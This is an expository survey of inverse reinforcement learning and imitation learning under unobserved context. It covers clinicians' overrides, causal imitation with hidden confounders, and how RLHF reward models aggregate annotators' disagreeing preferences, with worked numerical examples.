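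Judges respond to defendants' faces, which are a missing observation in the usual dataset. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) found that an algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in who goes to jail. But people can act on unrecorded facts without good reason. Acting on such facts helped the emergency doctors in the swapping test, while the bail judges' departures from the record seem to have made their decisions worse. A method that assumes near-optimal behaviour would treat both groups' decisions as good.

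The judges' results could also mean that judges care about more than crime. A judge who spares a defendant with a job or a sick parent will look erratic to an analyst who measures only later offences. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that such comparisons depend on specifying everything that counts for or against a decision. Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. He also notes that a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, which fixed tastes cannot fully explain.

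An experiment can also vary what people see. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with professional radiologists. Contextual information improved their performance on average, but an AI system's predictions did not, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Suppose the odds of disease start out even, and a radiologist and the AI system each raise them to 4 to 1 after seeing the same shadow. If the two opinions were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, but both rest on the same shadow, so the odds should stay near 4 to 1.

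This is good evidence that what a dataset leaves out can change decisions. People's preferences cannot explain an effect of information that the experimenters supplied. The result also means that a complete record would not be enough to justify assuming near-optimal behaviour, because people can have all the relevant information and combine it badly.

### Taxi routes and passengers' requests

Studies in reward learning rarely use random assignment or experiments. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) fitted several reward functions to the GPS tracks of taxis in Porto, Portugal. They open with the example that drivers may take different routes between the same two places because one passenger asks for the cheapest route and another for the fastest. The request is a missing observation, so all the drivers might share one reward function that rewards doing what the passenger asks.

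LiMIIRL replaces the random starting point of EM clustering with one based on the data. It adds up the features of each trajectory, groups trajectories with similar totals, and lets EM refine the groups. In an artificial grid world with three known reward functions, the average reward error was 3.70 with this start and 6.75 with a random one. The error is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards, after matching them to the true ones in the way that makes the error smallest. But both versions fitted new trajectories almost equally well, with negative log-likelihoods of 19.65 and 20.05. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the learned rewards are right, even when there are several reward functions.

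Nobody knows the true rewards for the Porto taxi data, so the model can be judged only by how well it fits. It described each of the road network's 292,604 segments by road type, number of lanes and region of the city. A preliminary clustering suggested about three groups. Snoswell and colleagues report that 85–90% of the taxi drivers appear to share a preference for higher speed limits, while the remaining rewards favoured other road types or the eastern suburbs. These percentages are actually shares of trips, because the method doesn't use the driver's identity. The initial grouping also ignores where a trip began or ended, so at that stage a driver taking a passenger home to the eastern suburbs can look like one who prefers to drive there.

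The study could not separate drivers' tastes from passengers' requests, but the public Porto dataset might make this possible. It has an anonymous number for each driver and, for taxis ordered by phone, one for each caller. An analyst could take trips between the same two places and compare them by driver and by caller. If requests explain the routes, one driver's routes should vary from caller to caller, and one caller's routes should be similar whoever is driving. Drivers' tastes would produce the opposite pattern. The trips would also need to have comparable traffic, since a driver who avoids a jam is responding to something else that the road features leave out.

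### Students who choose how to learn

In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied undergraduates who used software that teaches probability. For each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, watch the software solve it, or work through it together. The record had 142 features, such as time per step, hints requested and the share of correct entries.

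The researchers started with 128 students from two semesters and kept the 53 who had learned well, meaning they moved up a performance group between the pre-test and the post-test or stayed in the top one. They treated these students' choices as optimal or nearly so. EM clustering with four groups predicted 79.5% of the choices, compared with 73.7% for the same underlying method with a single group. When the researchers trained on one semester's 24 students and tested on the next semester's 29, accuracy was 74.5% with four groups and 66.9% with one.

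Islam and colleagues' method produces a policy for each cluster of students, so their evidence supports the claim that the students choose in several different ways. Their conclusion that the students have different reward functions goes further than this evidence. Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring, if the researchers assigned test students to clusters using the same choices that the model then had to predict.

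The design is better than random assignment in one respect. Everyone worked through the same twelve problems in the same order, so unrecorded facts about the problems can't explain why students differed. Unrecorded facts about the students still can, such as a deadline that evening. Because each student took part only once, a deadline would affect the whole session, just as a lasting dislike of worked examples would. A second session with each student would help to distinguish temporary circumstances from lasting preferences.

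Differences in knowledge could also explain why the students acted differently. Of the 53 students, 22 started in the top group, 17 in the middle and 14 at the bottom. Two students may both want to learn as much as possible, but the one who already understands Bayes' theorem will sensibly choose to work alone while the other asks to be shown. The performance features capture some of this, but not whether a student feels they have understood. Comparing the clusters' pre-test scores would be a simple check. Islam and colleagues report no significant differences between the clusters in post-test scores, learning gains or training time, but they had chosen the students for having learned well, and the smallest of the four clusters had only four people.

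In later work, Islam separates the quality of the demonstrations from the students' goals. Adding sessions from less successful students made the learned policy worse unless the method also ranked sessions by quality. Another method gives more weight to the individual decisions that seem to have contributed most to a good result. This approach describes real students better than assuming that they all choose well, but it doesn't explain why the good students differ from one another.

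### Clinicians who overrule software

Software that makes recommendations to doctors creates an unusual record of both what the system suggested and what the doctor did instead. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose learning from these overrides. A review they cite found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different change to the system.

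| Reason | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient mentions having stopped taking a drug | The recorded state |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The reward |
| Workflow | There is no time to advise the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval | The description of the workplace |
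| Capability | A nurse has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of that nurse's skill |

This comes closer than the other reward-learning work to distinguishing missing observations, preferences and skill. The data would also be unusually good because they include the clinician's identity, hundreds of decisions a week by the same person and, eventually, the patients' outcomes.

The main danger that Singh and colleagues have in mind is that a system will stop giving good advice because too few people can follow it. They imagine 50 clinicians, of whom 35 reject a recommended heart-failure drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack the confidence to prescribe it. A system that counted votes would conclude that the drug was a poor choice. Their remedy is to weight each response by

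β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated capability, from 0 to 1. Whether it works depends on the two constants. If the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 a perfect 1, and capability enters only as this weight, the 15 outweigh the 35 when 15(β₀ + β₁) is greater than 35(β₀ + 0.2β₁). That requires β₁ to be more than 2.5 times β₀.

It is less clear how the system would identify capable clinicians. Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the method estimates capability from how well the current reward model predicts a clinician's choices. If a doctor talks to patients at length and often learns things that aren't in the chart, that doctor's overrides will be hard to predict. The method will then rate the doctor as less capable and give those overrides less weight, even though they are the most informative. Singh and colleagues plan to catch such cases with a classifier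 that uses the type of override, the clinician's history, what other clinicians did and any stated reason. But the classifier relies on the reward and capability estimates, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the three will converge on the right answer.

Singh and colleagues therefore propose to check the result against patients' outcomes and to start again if the preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes. This is a sensible safeguard, but patients are not randomly assigned to clinicians, so a doctor whose overrides precede bad outcomes may just have sicker patients. The design could in principle separate differences in clinicians' preferences from missing observations, particularly if clinicians gave their reasons. So far, Singh and colleagues have proposed a framework but have not reported tests of its predictions.

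### Why skill fits neither view

The override model treats a lack of skill as randomness. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

σ(β(κ)[R(a′) − R(r)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and R is the value of an action. When the recommendation is better, the difference in brackets is negative and the probability is below one half for every level of capability. A less capable clinician gets closer to tossing a coin but never rejects good advice more often than not. Yet in Singh and colleagues' own illustration, nurse practitioners early in their careers override the correct recommendation 80% of the time. These nurses aren't choosing at random. They choose the option that is safe for someone who has never prescribed the drug.

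The less skilled radiologist also leaned in one direction, towards diagnosing pneumonia, and a separate softmax temperature for each person can't represent that either.

The two main views also fail to account for differences in skill. A method that infers several reward functions would predict the less skilled radiologist's diagnoses well, but it would overstate how much that radiologist wants to avoid missing cases. Minimum-perturbation IRL would presumably attribute the extra diagnoses to missing facts about the patients, although no facts are missing. Some of what it measured in intensive care may also be differences in skill.

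Skill is hard to classify because it fits partly under both explanations. Like a preference, it stays with a person from case to case, so it appears in the identity test as a difference between people. But a shared reward can explain the different actions if the demonstrator's ability is treated as part of the situation. If a nurse can't yet start the drug safely, referring the patient may be the best action by everyone's standards, including those of an experienced doctor who would prescribe the drug immediately.

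Training can show whether radiologists differ in skill or in what they want. If the less skilled radiologist in the made-up example learned to read X-rays as well as the other two, diagnoses would fall from 227 to 153 per 1,000 patients, with no change in what the radiologist wanted. The skilled colleague who diagnoses 227 patients for fear of missing a case would gain nothing from the same training.

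## What each explanation implies for a system that acts on the learned reward

A hospital that wants software to recommend treatments has to act on some explanation of its doctors' behaviour, even if the data can't show which one is right. We can compare the results of acting on each explanation for the 1,000 patients whose blood pressure guided the doctors but is missing from the dataset. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

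A system that treats the variation as noise fits one reward, under which B is better, and gives B to everyone. This is right for the three quarters of patients with high blood pressure, so the system scores 0.75. A system that infers two modes of behaviour and picks one at random for each patient, in the observed proportions, scores 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. If the hospital records blood pressure, a system can score 1. The table also gives the scores if one of the other explanations is true.

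| What the system does | A was always a mistake | Blood pressure explains the choice | Doctors want different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 by the majority's reward, 0 by the minority's |
| Picks a mode at random | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 by the majority's reward, 0.25 by the minority's |
| Learns again with blood pressure recorded | 1 | 1 | Same as giving everyone B |

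For the case in the last column, suppose that treatment A relieves symptoms, treatment B prolongs life, and a quarter of the doctors put relief first. More measurements of the patients would not settle which treatment the system should recommend. A record of who treated whom would let the system predict each doctor's choice, but someone would still have to decide whether it should follow the majority of doctors, the doctor on duty or the patient. Fitting one reward to all the decisions makes that choice by default, because the reward will favor whichever treatment was chosen most often.

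Giving everyone B looks fairly safe in the table only because both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that B harms patients with low blood pressure so much that giving it to them is worth −4. Giving everyone B now scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25, while giving everyone A scores 0.25. A system that can't see blood pressure should therefore give everyone A, the treatment that doctors chose for only a quarter of patients. The doctors, who could see the readings, would still have made the same decisions, and the fitted reward would still favour B by ln 3. So if a missing observation explains the split, a system without that observation can't work out the best treatment from the doctors' choices alone.

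### When copying works

Often nobody can recover the missing fact, perhaps because the demonstrations are old or the learner lacks a sensor. The learner may still be able to do as well as the demonstrator by copying, without knowing the reward. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is possible.

In one example, drones record the speeds and positions of cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, the speeds, the positions and the tail light all have arrows to the driver's acceleration and to the reward, which measures how well the driver did. Acceleration also has an arrow to the reward. The tail light is an unobserved confounder because it affects both the action and the reward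 but isn't recorded.

In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if the recorded variable and the unrecorded tail light match, and 0 if they differ. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. Whatever the recorded value is, the tail light matches it half the time, so the driver's actions look like coin tosses in the data. A learner that reproduces the frequencies of these actions perfectly chooses at random and scores 0.5.

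To check whether copying can work, the analyst deletes the diagram's arrows out of the action. Any remaining path between the action and the reward reflects something other than the action's own effect. If some set of recorded variables blocks all these paths, the learner can match the expert by taking each action as often as the expert did for the same values of those variables. If no set does, no method can guarantee a match in every world that fits the diagram. In the driving example, the path from acceleration back to the tail light and on to the reward stays open. Copying would work if the tail light affected the driver's action but not the reward.

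The same check distinguishes the doctors' tastes from their patients' blood pressure. Copying the doctors fails when blood pressure explains their choices, because it affects both the treatment and the result. If patients are comparable, a doctor's fixed taste affects only the treatment, so a system that gave treatment A to a random quarter of patients would get the same results for patients as the doctors did. But if each doctor's own values define success, taste also affects the reward, and copying fails again.

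Some missing observations don't make the learner perform worse. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner can't hear. If the learner has cameras on all sides, it can see the traffic that caused the horns and react to that instead. In the paper's simplified model, a learner with all these cameras matches the driver's perfect score, while one without side cameras scores 0.5.

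Recording more variables can also make copying worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model based on real drone recordings, whose data also included the braking of a car to the left. That car responded to the unrecorded tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. The demonstrator ignored the weather, but a learner that used the other car's braking reacted partly to it. The distance between the learner's distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.2937 when the learner used the braking and 0.0018 when it did not.

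If no set of variables passes the check, the data may still rule out the cases where copying fails. For example, if the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable, the learner can look for a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as the expert did. In a test where images of digits were part of the chain from action to reward, this method had an error of 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for plain copying.

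Copying may also be safe only in some situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a learner that doesn't know the speed limit. It averages the expert's speeds, so it drives too fast on winding roads and too slowly on highways. In heavy traffic, however, the limit doesn't affect how the expert drives, so the learner can copy safely. The paper proves that deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard once the analysis accounts for such exceptions, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

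### Later decisions that repair earlier ones

Kumor and colleagues extend the check to several decisions in a row. The analyst starts with the last decision and works backwards, replacing the expert's later choices with the learner's. Each decision must either pass the check for a single action or have no remaining effect on the reward.

The second possibility means that a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose a doctor chooses a first dose after seeing a symptom that the record omits, and that dose affects the outcome only through the choice of a second dose. Between the two doses, a test result arrives that reflects the symptom. The learner has to guess the first dose, but it can choose the second from the test result alone. If this way of choosing the second dose passes the check, the guess about the first does not affect the outcome.

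Kumor and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 randomly generated models with this structure. Its average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04%, compared with 0.26% for copying with all the recorded variables. Checking each decision separately would have led to the wrong conclusion that imitation was impossible. Both errors are small, and even for a structure where no method can guarantee a match, the usual ways of copying were off by only 0.19% on average. The examples in which a learner scores 0.5 and the expert scores 1 are worst cases that the researchers built, so they don't show how much reward a learner typically loses when an observation is missing.

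### Learning a reward from confounded behaviour

Inferring a reward first does not avoid the problem. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver who responds to an unrecorded horn and chooses correctly every time. Every action in the data therefore has a perfect result, in every recorded situation. A reward that is the same for every action fits this data, and the policy that standard IRL derives from it scores 0.5, while the expert scores 1.

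Their remedy is to choose the policy π that solves

min_π max_M (E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)])

Here Y is the reward and M ranges over all the worlds that fit both the causal diagram and the data. E_M[Y] is the expert's average reward in world M, and do(π) means that policy π replaces the expert. The method looks for the policy whose largest shortfall relative to the expert, across all these worlds, is as small as possible. If that shortfall is zero or negative, the policy does at least as well as the expert in every world that fits.

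Searching through all possible worlds is impractical, but Ruan and colleagues show that the problem reduces to an ordinary IRL problem if the policy uses a minimal set of variables that passes the sequential check. Existing algorithms, including GAIL, can then solve it. A survey, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the same formulation.

This approach can outperform the expert if the analyst knows something about the form of the reward. In one example, an expert who acts at random scores 0.5, and the learned policy scores 1. The analyst knows that the reward is αx + βz − γxz, where x is the action, z is the recorded situation and α lies between 0 and γ. This knowledge alone determines the best action, so the demonstrations contribute nothing to the improvement. Choosing x = 1 instead of 0 raises the reward by α when z is 0 and lowers it by γ − α when z is 1.

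*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, March 2026) reports a larger test, in which simulated robots learned to cross mazes. In the ant mazes, the expert knew which way its body was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The wind also pushed the robot, and the wind's pattern changed between training and testing. In the humanoid mazes, tremors had a similar role to the wind, and a vibration sensor had a similar role to the compass. The causal methods ignored the unreliable sensor. Two of them, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, were new and learned action values instead of copying actions directly. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

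| Maze | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal copying | Ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Tagor and colleagues report that the two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. They averaged the success rates before dividing by the expert's, so the easier mazes dominate the figure. In the medium humanoid maze, the methods reached 73% and 57% of the expert's rate. In the large one, even the expert rarely succeeded, and ordinary copying did nearly as well.

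The ant mazes still show how badly a learner can fail by relying on the wrong variable. The failure did not show up during training, when the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations and causal and ordinary versions of the same algorithm earned similar rewards. A hospital could miss the same kind of problem if it tested a system only on patients from the same period and wards as its training data.

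All these methods need someone to supply the causal diagram. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deals with cases where the causal structure is not available. According to Shao and colleagues, it finds that exact imitation is then impossible without additional assumptions.

### Finding out by acting

If the hidden context stays the same throughout an episode, a learner may be able to work it out from the consequences of its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when this works. One example is a game with five levers, where the same lever is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever it is but occasionally pulls another. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong.

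A learner trained only on the expert's recordings can misread its own history. It works out the probability of each context c as though the expert had made all the earlier choices:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) Π_i π_E(a_i | s_i, c) p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

The expert's actions π_E are evidence about the context because the expert could see it. The learner's own actions are not, so the correct calculation leaves out that factor:

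p(c | history) ∝ p(c) Π_i p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and that 30% of the signals are wrong. The learner pulls a lever at random and sees a minus. The probability that this lever is the correct one should fall from 20% to about 10%. The mistaken calculation raises it to 79%, because it treats the pull as an expert's, and an expert rarely pulls a wrong lever. Pulling the lever again and seeing another minus makes the learner even more confident that it is the correct one. With these pull rates, a single minus would bring the mistaken probability below 20% only if fewer than one signal in 37 were wrong.

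Swamy and colleagues call this repetition of past actions "latching". In one of their simulations, the offline learner was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps, no better than chance. Small changes in the error rates could make the same method succeed or fail. A learner that used the correct calculation matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

The general result has two conditions. The history must eventually reveal enough about the context (identifiability), and the expert must be able to recover from any mistake with limited loss of reward (recoverability). If the learner's remaining error on its own trajectories is ε and the loss during recovery is at most H, its long-run average shortfall is at most εH. For offline copying, the corresponding limit is the sum of the errors over the whole episode, and in some problems early mistakes do cause a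 shortfall that large. IRL methods that compare the expert's trajectories with the learner's own, such as GAIL, also have a guarantee that depends only on the long-run error.

Other tests used simulated robots that had to run at a particular speed. The expert knew the speed, but in one test the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five steps of history made offline copying worse, but caused no sharp decline for DAgger, a method in which the expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) points out that such access to the expert's policy is not always available, and that IRL can be unstable in practice.

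A hospital could benefit greatly from a system that switches treatments when the first one is wrong. Suppose each patient needs ten treatments, blood pressure stays the same, and the first response shows whether the treatment was right. Starting with B and switching if necessary scores (0.75 + 9)/10 = 0.975 per treatment, compared with 0.75 for always giving B. This calculation assumes recoverability, meaning that a wrong first treatment does no lasting harm.

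Neither the outcome test nor acting can reveal a hidden context that has no effect on what happens next, such as a doctor's taste or a driver's meeting. The factors p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c) are then the same for every context and cancel, so the learner's probabilities for the contexts never change and the system would have to ask about the context instead.

### Noise that the expert did not see

Shao and colleagues consider demonstrations that also contain noise hidden from the expert, like the operating costs that affected ticket prices after the airline's experts had set their margins. They write the recorded action as

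a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t

where u_t is what the expert saw and the dataset lacks, and e_t is the noise. Recent history can help a learner infer u_t, but it may also be correlated with e_t, so a learner that relies on it will copy some of the noise.

Their solution is to use older history. If the noise at one time is independent of the noise k steps earlier, the history up to that earlier point, h_{t−k}, can help predict the present situation without being correlated with the present noise. The method therefore looks for a policy π_h that satisfies

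E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. The method depends on knowing roughly how long the noise lasts. Using older history (a larger k) makes it more plausible that the history is independent of the noise, but older history also predicts the present less well. In Shao and colleagues' simulations, the method outperformed earlier ones that did not handle both kinds of hidden variable.

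The method learns a policy that averages what the expert would have done, given the history. That is sensible for ticket prices but not for overtaking, where averaging between passing on the left and passing on the right steers into the other car. Because the method learns from fixed demonstrations and uses history, latching may still be a risk once the learner acts on its own.

### When the record includes the results

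Recording the outcome of each action does not remove the problem either. Suppose the hospital records whether each of the 1,000 patients recovers, and that patients recover if and only if they receive the right treatment. Because the doctors always chose correctly, the recorded recovery rate is 100% for both A and B. A system that chose treatments by these rates would rank A and B equally and could give everyone A, which would help only a quarter of them.

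The data give the average reward for treatment a as

Σ_z r(x, z, a) p(z | x, a)

where x is the recorded state and z the blood pressure. A system that chooses without seeing z needs p(z | x) instead of p(z | x, a). Everyone who received A had low blood pressure, but only a quarter of all patients do. With the right weights, A has a recovery rate of 25% and B of 75%. Even then, the best the system can do is give everyone B and score 0.75.

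In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) study this problem for sequences of decisions and show that averaging the recorded rewards does not identify the expected reward of a new policy when a hidden context influenced the original decisions. Their correction uses earlier and current observations as indirect evidence (proxies) of the context. It can't work if the context changes independently at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the current context.

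The correction was tested in a simulated intensive-care ward with four recorded health states, three levels of treatment and a hidden risk profile that was either low or high. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one based on simple averages. From the second step onwards, the correction also gave more accurate predictions of how patients' conditions would develop.

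The correction in this test requires an invertible matrix that relates the recorded states to every combination of recorded and hidden state. An invertible matrix must be square, but the simulation has four recorded states and eight combinations, so it cannot meet this requirement. The small improvement is therefore not evidence that the method recovers the true expected reward.

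## The same dispute in preference data for language models

Companies that build chatbots also learn a reward function from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. Annotators often disagree about the same pair. They may value different things, or they may be reacting to something the dataset leaves out, such as the instructions they received.

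### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When a user asked who the South African president was, one language model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa. The user preferred the answer that named Ramaphosa.

For a prompt x, the reward model gives each response y a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

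σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same calculation as fitting a softmax policy to a decision between two actions. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. As before, only the gaps affect the fit.

Some methods train the chatbot on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same formula, so it also assumes that one r holds for every annotator. A common extension multiplies the gap by a reliability β that varies between annotators. Like the capability weight in the model of clinicians' overrides, this allows for careless annotators but not for two careful annotators who want opposite things.

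### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, represent the hidden context of each annotation by a variable z. A response a then has a utility u(a, z). The context can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the annotator was applying, or a random error of judgement. It therefore covers different values, missing observations and noise. The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

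p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z))

with ties counting as half.

The reward model has to give each response a single score whatever z was, so it combines the different contexts in some way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here A is the set of options, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. The Borda count is an option's average win rate against all the options in A, including itself. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century.

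The proof rests on a property of the best fit. For every option, the number of wins that the scores predict must equal the number it actually had:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, and the right side is the Borda count times the number of options, so scores and Borda counts must rank the options in the same order.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this rule favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that fewer people support strongly. It can also rank a response above one that the majority prefers. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, who all get nothing from a. Response c is worth 2 to everyone. On average a is worth 6, b 2.8 and c 2, and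 60% of people prefer a to either alternative. But 90% prefer b to c, which gives b a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for a, so the reward model ranks b first. If annotators had never seen c, a would have come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the company included.

### Four votes in five against a useful answer

Another of their examples is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read something else.

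Suppose that 20% of students gain 10 from the information and 80% lose 1 by having to read it. The average effect is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

But four in five students vote against it. The reward model scores responses with the information 1.39 lower than responses without it, and the company trains the chatbot to leave it out.

The votes would be the same if the low-income students gained only 3. The average effect would then be −0.2, so leaving the information out would be right by that standard. However many votes we collect, we cannot use them to tell a gain of 3 from a gain of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method of turning comparisons into a utility function, there is some population for which the method ranks the options differently from their expected utility, even with unlimited data. If people could report utilities directly, ordinary regression would recover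 the average.

If hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted ranking still matches expected utility under mild conditions. In the grant example, the ranking doesn't match because income affects the value of one particular response.

The students also might not have different values. They may all want to afford college without reading things that don't concern them, in which case income is a missing observation. A chatbot that asked about income could mention the grant only to those who would benefit, for an average gain of 2.

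Knowing who gave each answer would also let the company weight each person's labels separately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a developer who can do this can make the fitted reward match any weighted average of the individuals' preferences. With anonymous labels, the developer can reach at most one result, whichever questions they choose. But someone still has to choose the weights, and annotators who know that their answers will be combined may exaggerate. Under a Borda count, for example, voters can sometimes help their favourite by ranking its closest rival lower than they truly prefer it.

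### Measuring hidden context without naming it

Distributional preference learning has the reward model output a range of possible values for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads each response's probability over ten fixed values. The share of variation that the recorded text explains is

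r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

and the remainder is a measure of hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Combining the two sets leaves the reward model with no record of which criterion was used for each pair. But the criterion could initially be inferred from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion.

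| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is clearly lower when the data mix two criteria, so the method detects the hidden context that the researchers created. But a single r² value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in one version and to harmlessness alone in the other.

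The method can't identify the context it detects. If every annotator had received the same instructions, but half cared only about help and half only about harm, the labels could have been identical. Random error can also look the same. One of the paper's examples of hidden context is a person who adds normally distributed noise to each judgement, which fits the formula above exactly, with s equal to 1 for every response.

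Comparisons don't fully determine μ and s either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Neither change affects r². But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the predicted choices unchanged, and this would change an r² calculated over all prompts together. The paper proposes collecting data on how often a response, judged by itself, exceeds each of two fixed standards, which determines both the mean and the standard deviation.

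The estimated spread can be useful even when nobody knows its cause. Ranking responses by a low estimate of their value instead of the average made the reward model less likely to favour harmful responses and only slightly reduced its accuracy in judging helpfulness.

### Different people, different rewards

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a signal, for example by looking for latent types of user. One way to look for these types in the rankings themselves is to fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) instead builds on a method that fits a reward for each user, and splits that reward into population and individual parts.

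Fitting a new reward for every new person takes a lot of work. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, May 2026) trains one network to infer a person's reward from examples. The network reads several comparisons made by people who share a reward and predicts their next choice without retraining.

They prove that a simple transformer can stay wrong about a new type of person even after unlimited examples, and conclude that choices alone are not enough to adapt to such a person. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only a network with one simplified layer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which they assume, the log-odds of a person's choice equal the difference in reward between the two options, so enough comparisons by one person would reveal that difference.

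Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they care more. They use a standard model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. If a choice counts as +1 or −1, the reward gap is then

½ × (average choice) / (average time)

In the grant example, this model predicts that a student who gains 10 will answer in 0.05 units of time on average, and a student who loses 1 will answer in 0.23. Applied to each group separately, the formula returns the true values, +10 and −1. Applied to all the students together, it gives −0.44, although the true average is +1.2. Sun and colleagues therefore need to know which answers came from the same type of person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a different estimator recovers the population average even if each person is anonymous and makes only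 one choice. Both results depend on the model of response times, and people comparing chatbot responses would presumably spend much of that time reading.

In simulations, response times raised a GPT-2 network's accuracy on unfamiliar types of people from 69% to 88%, but lowered it on familiar types from 93% to 91%. In the test with real people, 42 participants chose between pairs of foods. After 16 examples, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63% to 71%. Neither test involved text. The network would presumably adapt in the same way to someone who likes short answers and someone following an instruction to prefer them.

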